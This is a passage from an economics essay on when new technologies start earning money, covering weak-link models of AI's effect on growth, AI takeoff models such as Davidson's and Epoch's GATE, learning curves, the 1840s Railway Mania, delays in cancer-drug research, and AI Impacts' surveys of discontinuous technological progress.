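The most generous assumption in the derivation is that every displaced worker moves straight to a task that still needs people. Jones and Tonetti also calculate what would happen if nobody moved. If the tasks that machines take over account for a share s of all spending, output rises to

[1/(1 − s)]^(σ/(1 − σ))

times its old level. They put software at about 2 per cent of the American economy, so unlimited software would raise output by less than 1 per cent when σ is 0.3. Cognitive work that someone could do remotely makes up about a third of the economy on their assumptions. Unlimited amounts of it would raise output by just under 20 per cent.

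In a simplified economy where people do every task at first, automating a third of tasks raises output by about 78 per cent if the displaced workers move to the remaining tasks, and by about 20 per cent if they don't. Most of the gain therefore comes from those workers doing other tasks. A translator can't become an electrician in a week, so some of the value of AI would arrive years after the technology.

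#### How good the evidence for weak links is

Jones and Tonetti have some evidence that σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is low. Studies of how easily firms can substitute machines for workers mostly find an elasticity well below 1, and σ should be lower still. Computers have also followed the pattern the model predicts. Their share of American business income rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 per cent in the late 1990s and has since fallen to about 3.0 per cent, even though computing power has grown enormously. The same could happen to companies that sell AI, because when machines make something abundant and sellers compete, its price can drop so far that customers spend less on it in total.

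The evidence on how many tasks machines already do is much weaker. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and judge how far each was automated in different years. By this measure, the automated share of American private business rose from 33 per cent in 1950 to 81 per cent in 2023. The results depend heavily on these judgements. In the main estimate, machines improve at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improve at theirs, but if the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, that minimum falls to 0.1 percentage points.

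Their forecasts vary even more. If machines keep improving as they have across private business, economic growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075, and average income in 2060 is 13 per cent higher than it would be if growth stayed constant. If all machines improve as quickly as those in the computer industry have, growth passes 6 per cent by 2030 and approaches 10 per cent by 2040. Income would then become infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always need people. No economy can have infinite income, so this result is better read as a sign that the model has stopped being reliable.

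In the slower forecast, growth is almost the same for about 75 years whether machines will eventually do every task or people will always have to do 3 per cent of them. After that, growth explodes if machines do every task and fades if people still have to do some. If the world is anything like this, decades of growth figures will not show how much of AI's value is still to come.

Jones (2026) concludes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that the large gains will come only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. He adds that the dangers may come sooner, because someone who wants to cause harm only needs to break one link. An AI that is superhuman at software engineering could help a criminal hack the financial system long before it could run a factory.

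People who expect AI to transform the economy soon mostly dispute the speed of automation. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) forecasts growth of at least 30 per cent a year by 2040, arguing that automation will come earlier than Jones is willing to imagine. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes much of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers to how seriously economists take bottlenecks. The formula is consistent with both views because it does not determine how long automation takes. Automating 99 per cent of tasks multiplies output a hundredfold whether it takes five years or a hundred.

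### Waiting for something better

A precursor may be good enough to use and cheap enough to buy but still sell badly because customers expect a better one soon. The economic historian Nathan Rosenberg wrote about this problem in 1976. It is worst when the product is cheap to buy but expensive to fit into a business, since a firm may have to reorganise its records, retrain its staff and change how it operates.

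Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Situational Awareness*, uses the cost of this work to argue that the value of AI could arrive abruptly. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expected AI companies to progress from chatbots to a "drop-in remote worker", an AI agent that could join a company, read its documents, use its software and spend weeks on a project alone. He argued roughly as follows:

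1. The systems that come before the drop-in worker need a lot of tedious work before a business can get much value from them.
2. The drop-in worker needs far less, because a firm can introduce it as it would a new employee.
3. AI companies may finish the drop-in worker before other businesses have finished adapting to the earlier systems.
4. Much of the value of the earlier systems would then go unused, and the jump in value when the drop-in worker arrives could be "somewhat discontinuous".

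Aschenbrenner's argument works even if nobody waits on purpose, because businesses may be slow. But a firm that believed him would also have a good reason to wait.

If a firm spends £300,000 fitting today's AI into its business and then saves £20,000 a month, it gets its money back in 15 months. If a drop-in AI worker will arrive in 12 months and make that preparation useless, the firm will have saved only £240,000 and lost £60,000, so it should wait. If the better system is two years away, the firm will save £480,000 first, so it should buy now.

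Now suppose that the better system is 12 months away but also needs £150,000 worth of preparation, such as tidying up the firm's records, and that the firm will already have done this if it buys today's AI. Buying early then costs an extra £150,000 rather than £300,000. The firm recovers that in seven and a half months and should go ahead. In general, and ignoring interest, a firm should buy now if

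(monthly saving × months until the better version) + later costs avoided > cost of preparation

Faster progress can reduce sales of the current product. Suppose firms' payback times are spread evenly between 0 and 36 months, and none of their preparation for today's system can be reused for the next one. If everyone expects a drop-in worker in 12 months, a third of firms buy today's system. If they expect it in six months, only a sixth do. The remaining firms buy when the drop-in worker arrives, so sales jump even though payback times are spread evenly across firms.

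But if a better version always seems to be a year away, a firm that keeps waiting gives up its savings every year. In the example, the firm should stop waiting once a new version would save more than £25,000 a month, because the savings would then cover the cost of preparation within 12 months, even if the firm had to repeat the preparation the year after.

Aschenbrenner's argument is weakest where it assumes that a drop-in AI worker will be easy to integrate. New employees need passwords, permission to spend money and somebody who answers for their mistakes, and an AI worker would need most of these too. A firm that has already arranged these for an earlier system can reuse that work. Sellers can also do the preparation themselves and charge by the month, which moves the risk away from the customer. Many uses, such as asking a chatbot to redraft a letter, need hardly any preparation.

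His argument is also mainly about how much value businesses get from AI, and AI companies can earn a lot before that value appears. For example, a business may pay for thousands of subscriptions that its staff barely use, which would pass the sale test without adding much to output.

Even a perfect drop-in remote worker would be limited by weak links, tasks it can't do such as laying bricks or nursing patients. On Jones and Tonetti's figures, unlimited remote work would raise output by just under 20 per cent if nobody changed jobs. An increase of that size within a year or two would be unusually fast, but it would fall far short of the full gain, which would also require retraining people and building robots. The calculation leaves out any faster research the AI workers might do, which Aschenbrenner expects to account for much of their effect.

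### Finding out which mechanism is at work

All four mechanisms can make revenue or output rise suddenly, so researchers can't identify the cause from the shape of the curve. A better approach is to find out what would persuade businesses that use little or no AI to use more of it.

A researcher could offer firms the current system free, with all the preparation done. If they still refuse, the system is probably below their capability thresholds. It would then be most useful to learn how widely those thresholds differ. The researcher could ask each firm to try the system on its own work and say what error rate it could accept. Similar answers from most firms would point to a sudden rise in value later.

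If firms refuse an early system at the normal price but accept it once someone else pays for the preparation, their problem is the cost of fitting it in. They may simply find that cost too high, or they may be waiting because they expect to repeat the preparation for the next version. To tell which, a researcher could inform some of the firms that the next version will reuse all the preparation. Those that were waiting should then be willing to pay for it themselves. Sales records can also reveal waiting, because orders should fall when a seller announces that a much better version is coming soon.

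For jobs with many steps, the usefulness of an unreliable machine depends largely on how long it takes to check a step compared with doing it. If checking takes a tenth of the time, the machine can be useful for years before it can work alone, but if checking takes nearly as long as the work, customers will have little use for the machine until it hardly ever fails.

Weak links show up in firms that already use AI heavily. Such a firm might produce ten times as many designs as before but sell no more products, while spending more and more on the stages after design. Likewise, in a whole economy, if people use far more AI every year but its share of total spending falls and output growth barely rises, the tasks that machines still can't do are holding back the rest.

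## Economic models of who pays until the technology works

When customers wait to buy a product until it is good enough or cheap enough, someone else has to pay to improve it in the meantime. How much that costs depends a lot on how quickly the product gets cheaper as firms make more of it.

### What it costs to become cheap

In 1936 the American aircraft engineer Theodore Wright reported that the labour needed to build an aeroplane fell by about 20 per cent each time the total number built doubled. Economists call this kind of relationship a *learning curve*. If a unit costs C₀ when firms have made Q₀ units in all, then once they have made Q units it costs

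C = C₀ × (Q / Q₀)^(−b)

A fall of 20 per cent per doubling means b is about 0.32. Q is the number of units ever made, so doublings come more slowly as a product ages.

Suppose a firm has made 1,000 units of a new product, which now costs £1,000 a unit to make, and an older product that does the same job sells for £100. If the unit cost falls by 20% each time cumulative output doubles, it will match the older product's price after n doublings, where 0.8ⁿ = 0.1. That takes about 10.3 doublings, so cumulative output must reach roughly 1,280 times its initial level, or about 1.28 million units.

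If every buyer along the way would pay only £100, the firm would spend £187 million making those units and get back £128 million, so somebody would have to cover the £59 million shortfall.

But some buyers, who form a *niche market*, may pay more because the older product doesn't suit them. Sales to a series of these markets can cover the firm's costs throughout their decline. In the table, buyers in each niche will pay what a unit costs when the firm starts serving them, and the firm profits because its costs keep falling while it fills their orders.

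| Units sold | Price the niche pays | Revenue | Cost of making them | Loss if buyers paid only £100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | £1,000 | £3.0m | £2.3m | £2.0m |
| 12,000 | £640 | £7.7m | £5.9m | £4.7m |
| 48,000 | £410 | £19.7m | £15.1m | £10.3m |
| 192,000 | £262 | £50.3m | £38.6m | £19.4m |
| 768,000 | £168 | £128.8m | £98.8m | £22.0m |
| 253,000 | £107 | £27.2m | £26.2m | £0.9m |

With all six niches, the firm makes about £50 million and needs no outside help after the first 1,000 units. If the fourth niche doesn't exist, the firm has to sell 192,000 units at £100 and loses £19.4 million on them. Its profits from the first three niches total only about £7 million, so it needs another £12 million. A patient investor might provide the money, since the fifth niche would make a profit of £30 million.

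The last column shows that more than two thirds of the loss comes after the unit cost has fallen by nearly three quarters, because by then the firm is making so many units. A government that stops its subsidy when a product looks nearly competitive could therefore be stopping before most of the loss has occurred.

The output required also depends heavily on the rate of learning. If costs fell by 30 per cent with each doubling of output, they would match the rival's price after output had grown about 88-fold. At 10 per cent, output would have to grow almost 3.8 million-fold. If the rival also improved and its price halved to £50, the firm would need 13.4 doublings at the original learning rate, or about 11,000 times its initial output.

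The economist Kenneth Arrow built learning of this kind into a model of economic growth in 1962. In his model, firms learn as a by-product of investing, and other firms benefit from what they learn. Private firms therefore invest less than would be best for society. In the example, a competitor who copied the first firm's methods could enter at the fifth niche without having paid for the earlier ones and undercut the first firm, which could no longer count on profits from the niches even though they would still exist.

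A learning curve also doesn't prove that making more units caused costs to fall. If costs fell mainly because researchers elsewhere invented better materials, a government that bought a million units early would have paid a high price and done little to make later units cheaper.

### Why companies avoid long waits

A private company may not develop even a product that is certain to make money if the money comes too late. Budish, Roin and Williams studied this using cancer drugs in *Do firms underinvest in long-term research?* (2013). American regulators usually approve a cancer drug only after a trial shows that patients live longer. A trial can show this quickly in patients with late-stage cancer, but it may take ten years or more in patients with early-stage cancer.

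Budish and colleagues give two reasons companies might prefer the shorter trial. Managers or investors may care too much about quick returns. Patents also run for a fixed term, and companies usually file for one soon after developing the drug in the laboratory, so a long trial uses up years of protected sales.

Suppose a patent lasts 20 years from the start of a drug's trial, the drug earns £100 million a year from the end of the trial until the patent expires, and the company wants a return of 10 per cent a year. With a five-year trial, the drug's future income is worth about £472 million to the company when the trial starts. With a 15-year trial, it is worth £91 million. Even if the slower drug also got 15 years of protected sales, its income would be worth only £182 million, because it would arrive ten years later.

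Actual research follows this pattern. According to The Journalist's Resource, a digest of research for reporters, about 12,000 of the trials studied were for metastatic cancer and just over 6,000 were for localised cancer. Metastatic cancer, which has spread through the body, has a five-year survival rate of about 10 per cent, compared with about 70 per cent for localised cancer. More than 17,000 trials were for recurrent cancer, and fewer than 500 were for prevention.

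These counts alone don't show that companies are avoiding long trials, because early-stage cancer might be harder to treat with drugs, or patients close to death might be willing to pay more. To separate these explanations, Budish and colleagues looked at leukaemias and lymphomas, as the American Economic Association's *Are there "missing" cancer drugs?* (2015) describes. Trials for these blood cancers can routinely use white blood cell count as a surrogate endpoint, an early biological sign that predicts survival. A trial in patients likely to live for many years therefore needn't take much longer than one in patients who are not.

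Between 1973 and 2003, survival improved for both the more and the less deadly blood cancers, but for other cancers it improved mainly for the deadlier ones. Budish and colleagues take this difference as evidence that companies would have developed more drugs if they could have sold them sooner. According to The ASCO Post, a newspaper for cancer doctors, they estimate that Americans diagnosed in 2003 alone lost 890,000 years of life for lack of these drugs. The missing drugs would be worth tens of billions of dollars a year.

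This is good evidence that waiting discourages private research, though it doesn't come from an experiment. Blood cancers differ from solid tumours in other ways that could also have helped researchers, such as how easily doctors can take samples. A surrogate endpoint lets a company earn income from a drug sooner without changing the drug, but a company developing a new kind of reactor has no similar way to start selling before the reactor works.

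A precursor can also do a lot of good while being a poor investment. At Nordhaus's average of 2.2 per cent, a precursor worth £100 million to society would earn the innovator £2.2 million in extra profit. If development cost £3 million more than planned, the investors would have done better to put their money elsewhere, but society would still be about £97 million better off.

So the seller's expected profit is a poor guide to whether a government should cover the £59 million in the learning example. The government needs to know what users will gain. But some unprofitable precursors, such as the Scheutz difference engine, weren't much use to their buyers either.

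### Paying in advance for the railways

Investors can pay for the next version of a technology before it has earned any money, because they expect it to earn money later. In Britain in the 1840s, they paid for most of a national railway network this way.

If the full version is that national network, the precursors are the separate lines already running in 1843, which passed the sale and profit tests. *Managerial Failure in Mid-Victorian Britain?* (Campbell and Turner, 2015) reports that just over 40 companies operated these lines, with an average of 36 miles of track each. Dividends rose from 4.7 per cent of invested capital in 1843 to 7.0 per cent in 1847.

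Good dividends encouraged people to propose many more lines. Parliament approved 91 miles of new railway in 1843, 2,700 in 1845 and 4,538 in 1846, according to *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (Odlyzko, 2010). Investment peaked at about £44 million in 1847, when the national budget was about £50 million. Almost all of the investment came from private individuals, whereas governments elsewhere paid for much of the building.

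The new lines disappointed nearly everyone who paid for them. Odlyzko (2012), in *The Railway Mania*, compares what promoters promised with what happened:

| Per mile of new line | Promised | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Construction cost | about £20,000 | £30,000 to £40,000 |
| Yearly revenue | about £2,000 | mostly £1,000 to £1,500 |

Investors had expected yearly revenue, before operating expenses, of about 10 per cent of the construction cost. They got roughly 2.5 to 5 per cent. An index of railway shares fell by 64 per cent between the summer of 1845 and the end of 1849. Charlotte Brontë held shares in the York and North Midland Railway that had been issued at £50 and once reached £120, but by then they were worth £20. In 1850 that company earned a return of 10.1 per cent on its older lines and lost 0.3 per cent on its lines from the boom. Dividends across the industry had fallen to 2.7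 per cent by the end of that year.

Odlyzko thinks investors ignored reliable figures showing that there wouldn't be enough traffic. Campbell and Turner emphasise competition and compare the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does what is best for itself and all end up worse off. The companies might have done best if none had expanded, but any that stood still would have lost passengers to rivals who built nearby. Among the sections of line that existed in 1843, the share with no alternative route fell from 67 per cent that year to 18 per cent by 1850.

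Both explanations can be right. Competition explains why a sensible manager would build an unprofitable branch line. It doesn't explain why people bought shares in new companies that had no traffic to defend, and Odlyzko's explanation seems better for those purchases.

A great many of the railways were still built, and the network roughly tripled in length. Even after the shares had collapsed, investment in 1850 was higher than in any year before 1845, because owners had already spent so much that finishing a line for a small return was better than abandoning it. Investors' expectations only had to last until construction was well under way.

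British railways returned much more to society as a whole than to their shareholders. *How Good Was The Profitability Of British Railways, 1870-1912?* (Mitchell, Chambers and Crafts, 2009) cites the historian Gary Hawke's estimate that railway investment from 1830 to 1870 gave a social return of 15 to 20 per cent a year, counting both the owners' earnings and the benefits to users. The major companies earned only about 5 per cent on their capital in 1872, according to the same paper. The gap is large, though approximate because the periods differ.

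The railways also complicate the funding test. Mitchell and colleagues note that railway companies rarely kept back earnings to pay for new construction before about 1900, so income from the early lines mostly didn't pay for the later ones directly. Other people paid for the later lines because they saw the early ones earning money. Early income can finance a technology in this indirect way even when it is tiny compared with the cost of the next version. But investors can easily misread that income. The first railway lines had connected the most populous districts, and investors were wrong to expect similar traffic from later ones.

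### Davidson's model of AI takeoff

In 2023 Tom Davidson, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, built a model of AI progress in which useful early systems help bring about later ones. His *Takeoff speeds report* focuses on the time between AI that could do 20 per cent of cognitive tasks and AI that could do all of them. The research group Epoch AI wrote the code and put a version online where anyone can change the numbers, which it describes in *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*.

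The main input is *effective compute*, the amount of computing power multiplied by how efficiently the algorithms use it. A user of the model also chooses how much effective compute AI needs to do every cognitive task, how much less it needs to do 20 per cent of them, how fast spending grows and how much research improves chips and algorithms. The model then runs roughly as follows:

1. Companies spend more on chips and research, so effective compute rises.
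2. With more effective compute, AI can do a larger share of tasks.
3. AI takes over some of the work in the economy and in AI research itself, which raises output and makes chips and algorithms improve faster.
4. Once AI is valuable enough for investors to notice, they increase their spending more quickly, and effective compute rises faster still.

Davidson's takeoff starts when AI can do 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, with each task weighted by what people earned from it in 2020. If people earned $40 trillion from cognitive tasks that year, for example, that 20 per cent would account for $8 trillion. Even if sellers of AI charged only a tenth of that amount, they would take in $800 billion a year, so AI could already be a very large business when the takeoff starts.

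Davidson's main result is the three-year takeoff already mentioned, and *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* adds that he expects significantly superhuman AI within another year. The length of the takeoff depends heavily on how much more effective compute AI needs to do the last 80 per cent of tasks. Davidson's central guess was about 10,000 times as much, which would take four years to reach if effective compute grew tenfold every year, or two if it grew a hundredfold. If the last tasks needed 100 million times as much, tenfold growth would take eight years. Nobody can measure this gap until AI can do the last tasks.

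*What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* describes a more basic assumption of the framework, that AI capabilities increase continuously with more training compute and better algorithms. Yudkowsky directly challenges this assumption with his chimpanzee example. Davidson's model can't settle the disagreement because it assumes that capabilities increase this way.

Davidson also assumes that businesses can put AI to use without much trouble. He counts a task only if adapting to AI would be profitable and would take less than a year for an organisation that made it a priority. This excludes tasks where AI needs years of preparation, but organisations may still not make the effort, or regulators may not let them. Davidson warns that his forecasts for economic output leave out various such delays. If the delays are long, early AI earns less, and investors have less reason to speed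 up their spending.

Weak links can also make output in the model lag behind AI. If machinery and technology are held fixed, unlimited cognitive work raises output only about fourfold. This is still far more than Jones and Tonetti's figure for unlimited remote work when nobody changes jobs, because the two calculations make different assumptions about which work AI can do and how much the remaining tasks limit output.

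Davidson takes a middle position on Christiano's question of how suddenly growth will speed up. He compares how long each doubling of world output takes with how long the previous one took. Christiano's best guess was that each would take about half as long as the one before. Davidson expects a couple of doublings to take a third or a quarter as long, and puts the chance that one will take less than an eighth as long at more than 20 per cent.

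His model also implies that, for a given amount of compute needed to reach AGI, a faster takeoff means AGI arrives later. If early systems aren't useful until near the end, they do little before then to raise investment or speed up research. Valuable early systems make AGI arrive sooner and also give people more time between the first large effects and the last.

Trent Kannegieter, who reviewed the report and presented his criticisms to Davidson, offers five arguments for expecting AGI later than Davidson's median date. But a later date doesn't by itself mean a slower takeoff. AI could take twenty years longer to reach 20 per cent of tasks and still go from there to 100 per cent in three years.

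### GATE and the investor who knows the future

In Davidson's model, the user sets how quickly spending on AI grows before and after investors notice its value. Epoch AI's later model, *GATE* (2025), instead calculates the best amount to spend. It has three parts. The first turns investment in chips, data centres and research into effective compute. The second turns effective compute into automation, by increasing the share of tasks AI can do and providing more digital workers for each task. The third calculates the effect on output, some of which is reinvested in AI.

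Users of GATE can change how well AI substitutes for people, how much research improves chips and algorithms, how costly it is to build capacity quickly, and how much compute full automation needs. They can also choose whether displaced workers all move to the remaining tasks or all stop working permanently.

The main result is a feedback loop. Automation raises output, which provides more money for AI and makes further automation more valuable, so growth can accelerate. Construction costs, scarce natural resources and tasks that AI can't yet do slow the loop.

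The most important assumption here, in the basic version of GATE, is that a benevolent planner chooses all spending to give people the most consumption over time and knows exactly what AI will be able to do. The planner therefore doesn't need early versions as evidence that the technology will work. If the full version will be valuable enough, the planner pays for it even if the early versions earn nothing.

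Real investors are less sure, which makes early income much more important to them. Suppose a project costs £100 billion and will pay £200 billion in four years if it works. At an interest rate of 10 per cent, that payment is worth £137 billion today, so someone certain of success would invest. Someone who thought the chance of success was 50 per cent would value it at only £68 billion and refuse. But suppose early versions were sure to bring in £20 billion at the end of each of the first two years. That income is worth about £35 billion today, little more than a third of the project's cost, but it would raise the doubtful investor's valuation to £103 billion, enough to go ahead.

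*GATE* suggests that uncertainty should lead to less investment and slower automation, and its model has an optional setting in which uncertain investors learn from what AI achieves. Another setting reduces spending on research to allow for benefits that investors don't receive. This second setting is important because private companies count only their own share of the gains, so they could spend far less than the model's planner, who counts everything society gains.

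Companies could also spend more than the planner would. The planner would never build two railways where one was enough, but companies in the 1840s did so to keep traffic from their rivals. AI companies afraid of falling behind may have a similar reason to invest more than their income justifies. GATE leaves out market competition, so it can't show which of these errors would be larger.

The model also leaves out possible shortages of training data, new kinds of work that people might start doing, and technological progress outside AI. A data shortage could make its forecasts too fast, while progress outside AI could make growth faster than it predicts.

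## Surveys that count jumps in past technologies

Davidson's model of takeoff assumes that AI improves continuously. One way to judge this assumption is to check how often other technologies have improved in sudden jumps. The research group AI Impacts began collecting records for this purpose in 2015, and its *Discontinuous progress investigation* eventually covered 38 trends in about 21 areas, from the height of buildings to the price of books.

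### How to measure a jump in years

The researchers asked the public for examples of abrupt progress and offered a bounty for good ones. They then chose a measure for each example, such as the pounds of cotton one person could clean in a day, and looked for historical figures. For each new figure, they worked out how far ahead of the earlier trend it was. If progress had been steady, the calculation is

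jump in years = (new value − last value) ÷ earlier progress per year − years since the last value

In AI Impacts' example, a measure that has been rising by 2 units a year goes from 600 to 800 in five years. Those 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate, so the jump is 95 years. If the measure had been doubling at regular intervals, the calculation counts doublings instead. A measure that used to double every ten years and then grows eightfold in five has made 30 years of progress, a jump of 25 years.

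A jump can therefore look very large because earlier progress was slow. If the measure in the first example had been rising by 20 units a year, the same 200 units would be a jump of only five years.

The result also depends on how the researcher extends the earlier trend. The steamship *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any ship before it. It was about 400 years ahead of a steady or exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of the even steeper curve that the Royal Navy's largest ships had been following.

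AI Impacts counted jumps of at least ten years and called those of at least a hundred years *large*. It also called jumps *robust* if its researchers judged them clearly outside any plausible continuation of the earlier trend.

### Ten large jumps

They found ten events that caused large, robust jumps:

| Event | What jumped | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | Height of structures | over 1,000 |
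| *Great Eastern* | Size of ships | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | Length of a bridge span | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | about 7,000 |
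| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of crossing with a weapon | about 500 |
| A new superconductor, 1987 | Highest working temperature | 140 |

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32 per cent, had at least one jump this large. On average, these jumps made up 1.4 per cent of the new figures in a trend but 14 per cent of its total progress.

AI Impacts picked the trends because they looked likely to contain jumps, so it treats these rates as a loose upper bound. If the 38 trends came from a pool of 1,000 and none of the others had a large jump, the true share would be 1.2 per cent rather than 32. The rates could also be too low, because the researchers could study some trends only over short periods and may have missed jumps outside them.

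Many of the figures are also unreliable. In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Grace (2020) expects small corrections but would be surprised if the list of ten events gained or lost more than three.

Few of the ten were products with ordinary customers. Rulers or governments ordered the pyramid, the Paris Gun, the bomb and the missile. The superconductor was a laboratory material, and John Alcock and Arthur Brown made the 1919 flight to compete for a newspaper's prize. The *Great Eastern* was a commercial ship, but it never filled its cargo holds and ran at a loss for years until its owners sold it. The list therefore can't show how often income jumps.

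### Features jump more often than overall performance

AI Impacts also sorted the trends by what they measured, which is more relevant to earnings. A *feature* is something good about a technology that isn't its whole purpose, such as the size of a ship. A *performance* measure, such as how much cotton a worker can clean with a gin, is closer to the technology's purpose. A *value* measure also accounts for costs. The table includes every jump of at least ten years, whether or not it was robust.

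| Kind of measure | Number of trends | Jumps per trend | Trends with any jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features of products | 16 | 4.6 | 81% |
| Technical features, such as particle energy | 8 | 1.0 | 50% |
| Performance of products | 6 | 0.3 | 33% |
| Everything else, including value | 8 | 0.6 | 13% |

Product features had 4.6 jumps per trend, compared with 0.7 across the other 22 trends. This is probably because an engineer can improve one feature very quickly by sacrificing others. For example, the German army's Paris Gun fired shells 25 miles into the air, when the previous record was about one mile. But its shells carried little explosive, its barrel needed frequent replacement, and it could only hit something as large as a city. A measure that combined altitude with explosive load, barrel life and accuracy would have risen much less, if at all.

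Nuclear weapons show the same contrast. Over about a thousand years, explosives had improved from roughly half the power of TNT per unit of weight to twice as much as TNT. The first nuclear weapons had about 4,500 times as much. Yet AI Impacts found no clear improvement in the cost-effectiveness of explosives, which fits Christiano's claim that the first bombs did not greatly improve destruction per dollar. The cost estimates are weak, though, and they may miss much of what the American government was paying for, since destroying a city with one aircraft is worth more to an army than delivering the same explosive power over hundreds of flights.

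The comparison between features and value has two weaknesses. Two measures of Royal Navy ship size account for 17 of the survey's 88 jumps, and none of those 17 counts as a jump if the researcher expects the steeper curve. There are also very few measures of value, so the table is better evidence that features often jump than that value rarely does.

Some important inventions caused no clear jump in either. Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793 probably raised the amount of cotton a worker could clean to 10 to 25 years ahead of trend, but its effect on costs is unclear. American cotton production had been growing just as fast before the gin, and people kept using other methods for at least sixty years afterward.

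The Haber process, which makes ammonia for fertiliser, may be a case where an ordinary improvement crossed a price threshold. According to AI Impacts' *Incomplete case studies of discontinuous progress* (2020), it used about 60 per cent less energy than a method from eight years earlier, which had been at least 50 per cent better than its predecessor. The Haber process seems to have made ammonia affordable, but farmers took it up gradually, and production of a rival fertiliser peaked some thirty years after the process reached industrial scale. AI Impacts has since found a complication in the energy data and withdrawn its verdict for now, so the case is only suggestive.

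### How gradual progress produced a jump over the Atlantic

Aircraft improved gradually before 1919, but none could fly the roughly 1,600 miles needed to cross the Atlantic nonstop. Until then, ocean liners held the record for the fastest crossing, regardless of how fast aircraft could fly.

Grace works out what would have happened without that limit. The Wright Flyer could reach about 30 miles an hour in 1903, roughly the average speed of the record-holding liner in 1909. If it could have crossed the Atlantic at that speed, it would have been only six years ahead of the ships, too little to count as a jump. Aircraft then got faster more quickly than ships did, but none of that improvement showed in the record for crossing the Atlantic until 1919, when Alcock and Brown's plane had enough range to make the trip. They crossed in about 16 hours, at around four times the speed of the fastest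 liner.

Intercontinental missiles made a similar jump for a slightly different reason. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so it can only go far if it starts fast. Crossing the Atlantic at its narrowest requires a speed of about 7,000 knots, and the fastest aircraft in the record at the time flew at under 300. The first missile able to cross it therefore had to break the speed record by a huge margin. Grace points out that someone who watched rockets improve could have predicted this.

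An investor might predict some jumps in income in the same way, by tracking the feature that keeps customers from buying. But other obstacles may remain once that feature is good enough, as they did with the first Atlantic cable. Alcock and Brown's plane also had enough range to cross the Atlantic, but it was a modified bomber, and they took about the shortest route and crash-landed in Ireland.

### A less selective sample

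Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, tried to avoid AI Impacts' selection problem by taking 50 technologies from a list on Wikipedia, whose editors presumably weren't looking for jumps. He read about each one, usually in its Wikipedia article, and judged whether it had ever jumped. He thought 19 had, 13 might have and 18 probably hadn't. He judged that 12 of the 50 (24 per cent) had made big jumps, including aviation, printing, radar and aluminium.

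Sempere guessed that a third of the 12 would meet AI Impacts' standard for a large, robust jump, or 4 in 50 (8 per cent). A researcher from AI Impacts found this reasonable but possibly too high. The group had studied seven of the technologies that Sempere considered plausible big jumps and had confirmed jumps in three, more than the third he assumed. But some of his categories, such as robotics, are very broad and contain many technologies, any of which might have jumped, so the rate for a single technology could be substantially lower. Even 8 per cent is far below 32 per cent, as one would expect from a less selective list.

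Sempere also relied on quick judgements, and he warned that his interest in jumps might make him see too many. Readers disputed some of his cases. He had counted transistors because a new type introduced around 1960 eventually became far smaller than the old one, but the new type was slower and less reliable at first, and calculations per dollar kept rising at about the same rate. One reader also objected to petroleum, because people may suddenly use much more of a better fuel even if it only slightly improves their ability to heat their homes. That is a good objection if the question is about performance, but an oil company's income depends on how much fuel people buy, so a small improvement that makes everyone switch could cause a very large jump in income.

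Another critic doubted that counting jumps was useful at all, arguing that a historian with enough old records and hindsight can make almost anything look gradual. The critic thought it better to ask whether the effects were sudden for the people they hit. European ships improved over centuries, for example, but their effect on the Aztecs was still sudden. Sempere replied that he hadn't made jumps look gradual in this way. He counted radar as a jump because engineers improved it so quickly during the Second World War, even though they built a series of steadily better versions.

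Even a technology that jumps at some point may not do so while an investor or government is waiting for it. Excluding printing, the big jumps Sempere found came on average 88 years after the technology began, counting from 1750 for older technologies. He therefore estimated that a technology that has a big jump at some point has roughly a 1 per cent chance of it each year. If only a tenth of technologies ever have one, the chance for a technology chosen at random is about 0.1 per cent a year.

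### First versions and what came before them

Rick Korzekwa, drawing on the same AI Impacts research, observed that first versions almost always have little practical use. He thinks the main reason is that the easiest way to reach a milestone is to ignore everything else a user might want. For example, Theodore Maiman won the race to build a laser while his rivals were working on designs that had clearer practical value but were much harder to get right.

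First versions also tend to improve quickly. The speed of crossing the Atlantic took about 300 years to double under sail and about 50 under steam, and then doubled twice in less than 40 years with aircraft. Similarly, in Grace's wider survey, 15 of the 38 trends had at least one sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of them such a change coincided with a jump. If this holds more widely, a useless first version could mean that a useful one is fairly close. Korzekwa admits there are exceptions, such as computer hardware, which kept improving at a very steady rate when the underlying technology changed.

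He presents these patterns as impressions and has not tested them statistically. His sample is biased, he has looked for counterexamples only informally, and he gives even odds that at least one pattern is mostly wrong. He also leaves out inventions that have been useful only in scientific research.

The meaning of "first version" matters even more for the question of early income. Korzekwa starts counting when somebody crosses a major milestone, such as sending a telegram across the Atlantic. But telegraphs were already in use on land, and Alcock and Brown's aeroplane was a modified bomber. The first version to cross a milestone can be nearly useless even when its precursors have been selling for years. Korzekwa's pattern is therefore a reason to doubt that the first device of a new kind will sell, but it doesn't suggest that nothing related has sold before.

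### Steady trends in cost and performance

Researchers who study costs find a smoother picture. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, collected the unit costs or prices of 66 technologies and studied the 53 that were clearly getting cheaper. Their basic model is

log(cost this year) = log(cost last year) + μ + random shock

where μ is the technology's usual yearly change, negative if the cost is falling. The shocks add up over time, so forecasts get worse the further ahead they look. In the simplest version, with five yearly changes to learn from, the typical error ten years ahead is five times the error one year ahead.

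Farmer and Lafond tested the model by making 6,391 forecasts as if from various past dates, looking up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew about as fast as a version of the model with correlated shocks predicted. Some trends broke, but not often or badly enough to make forecasting useless.

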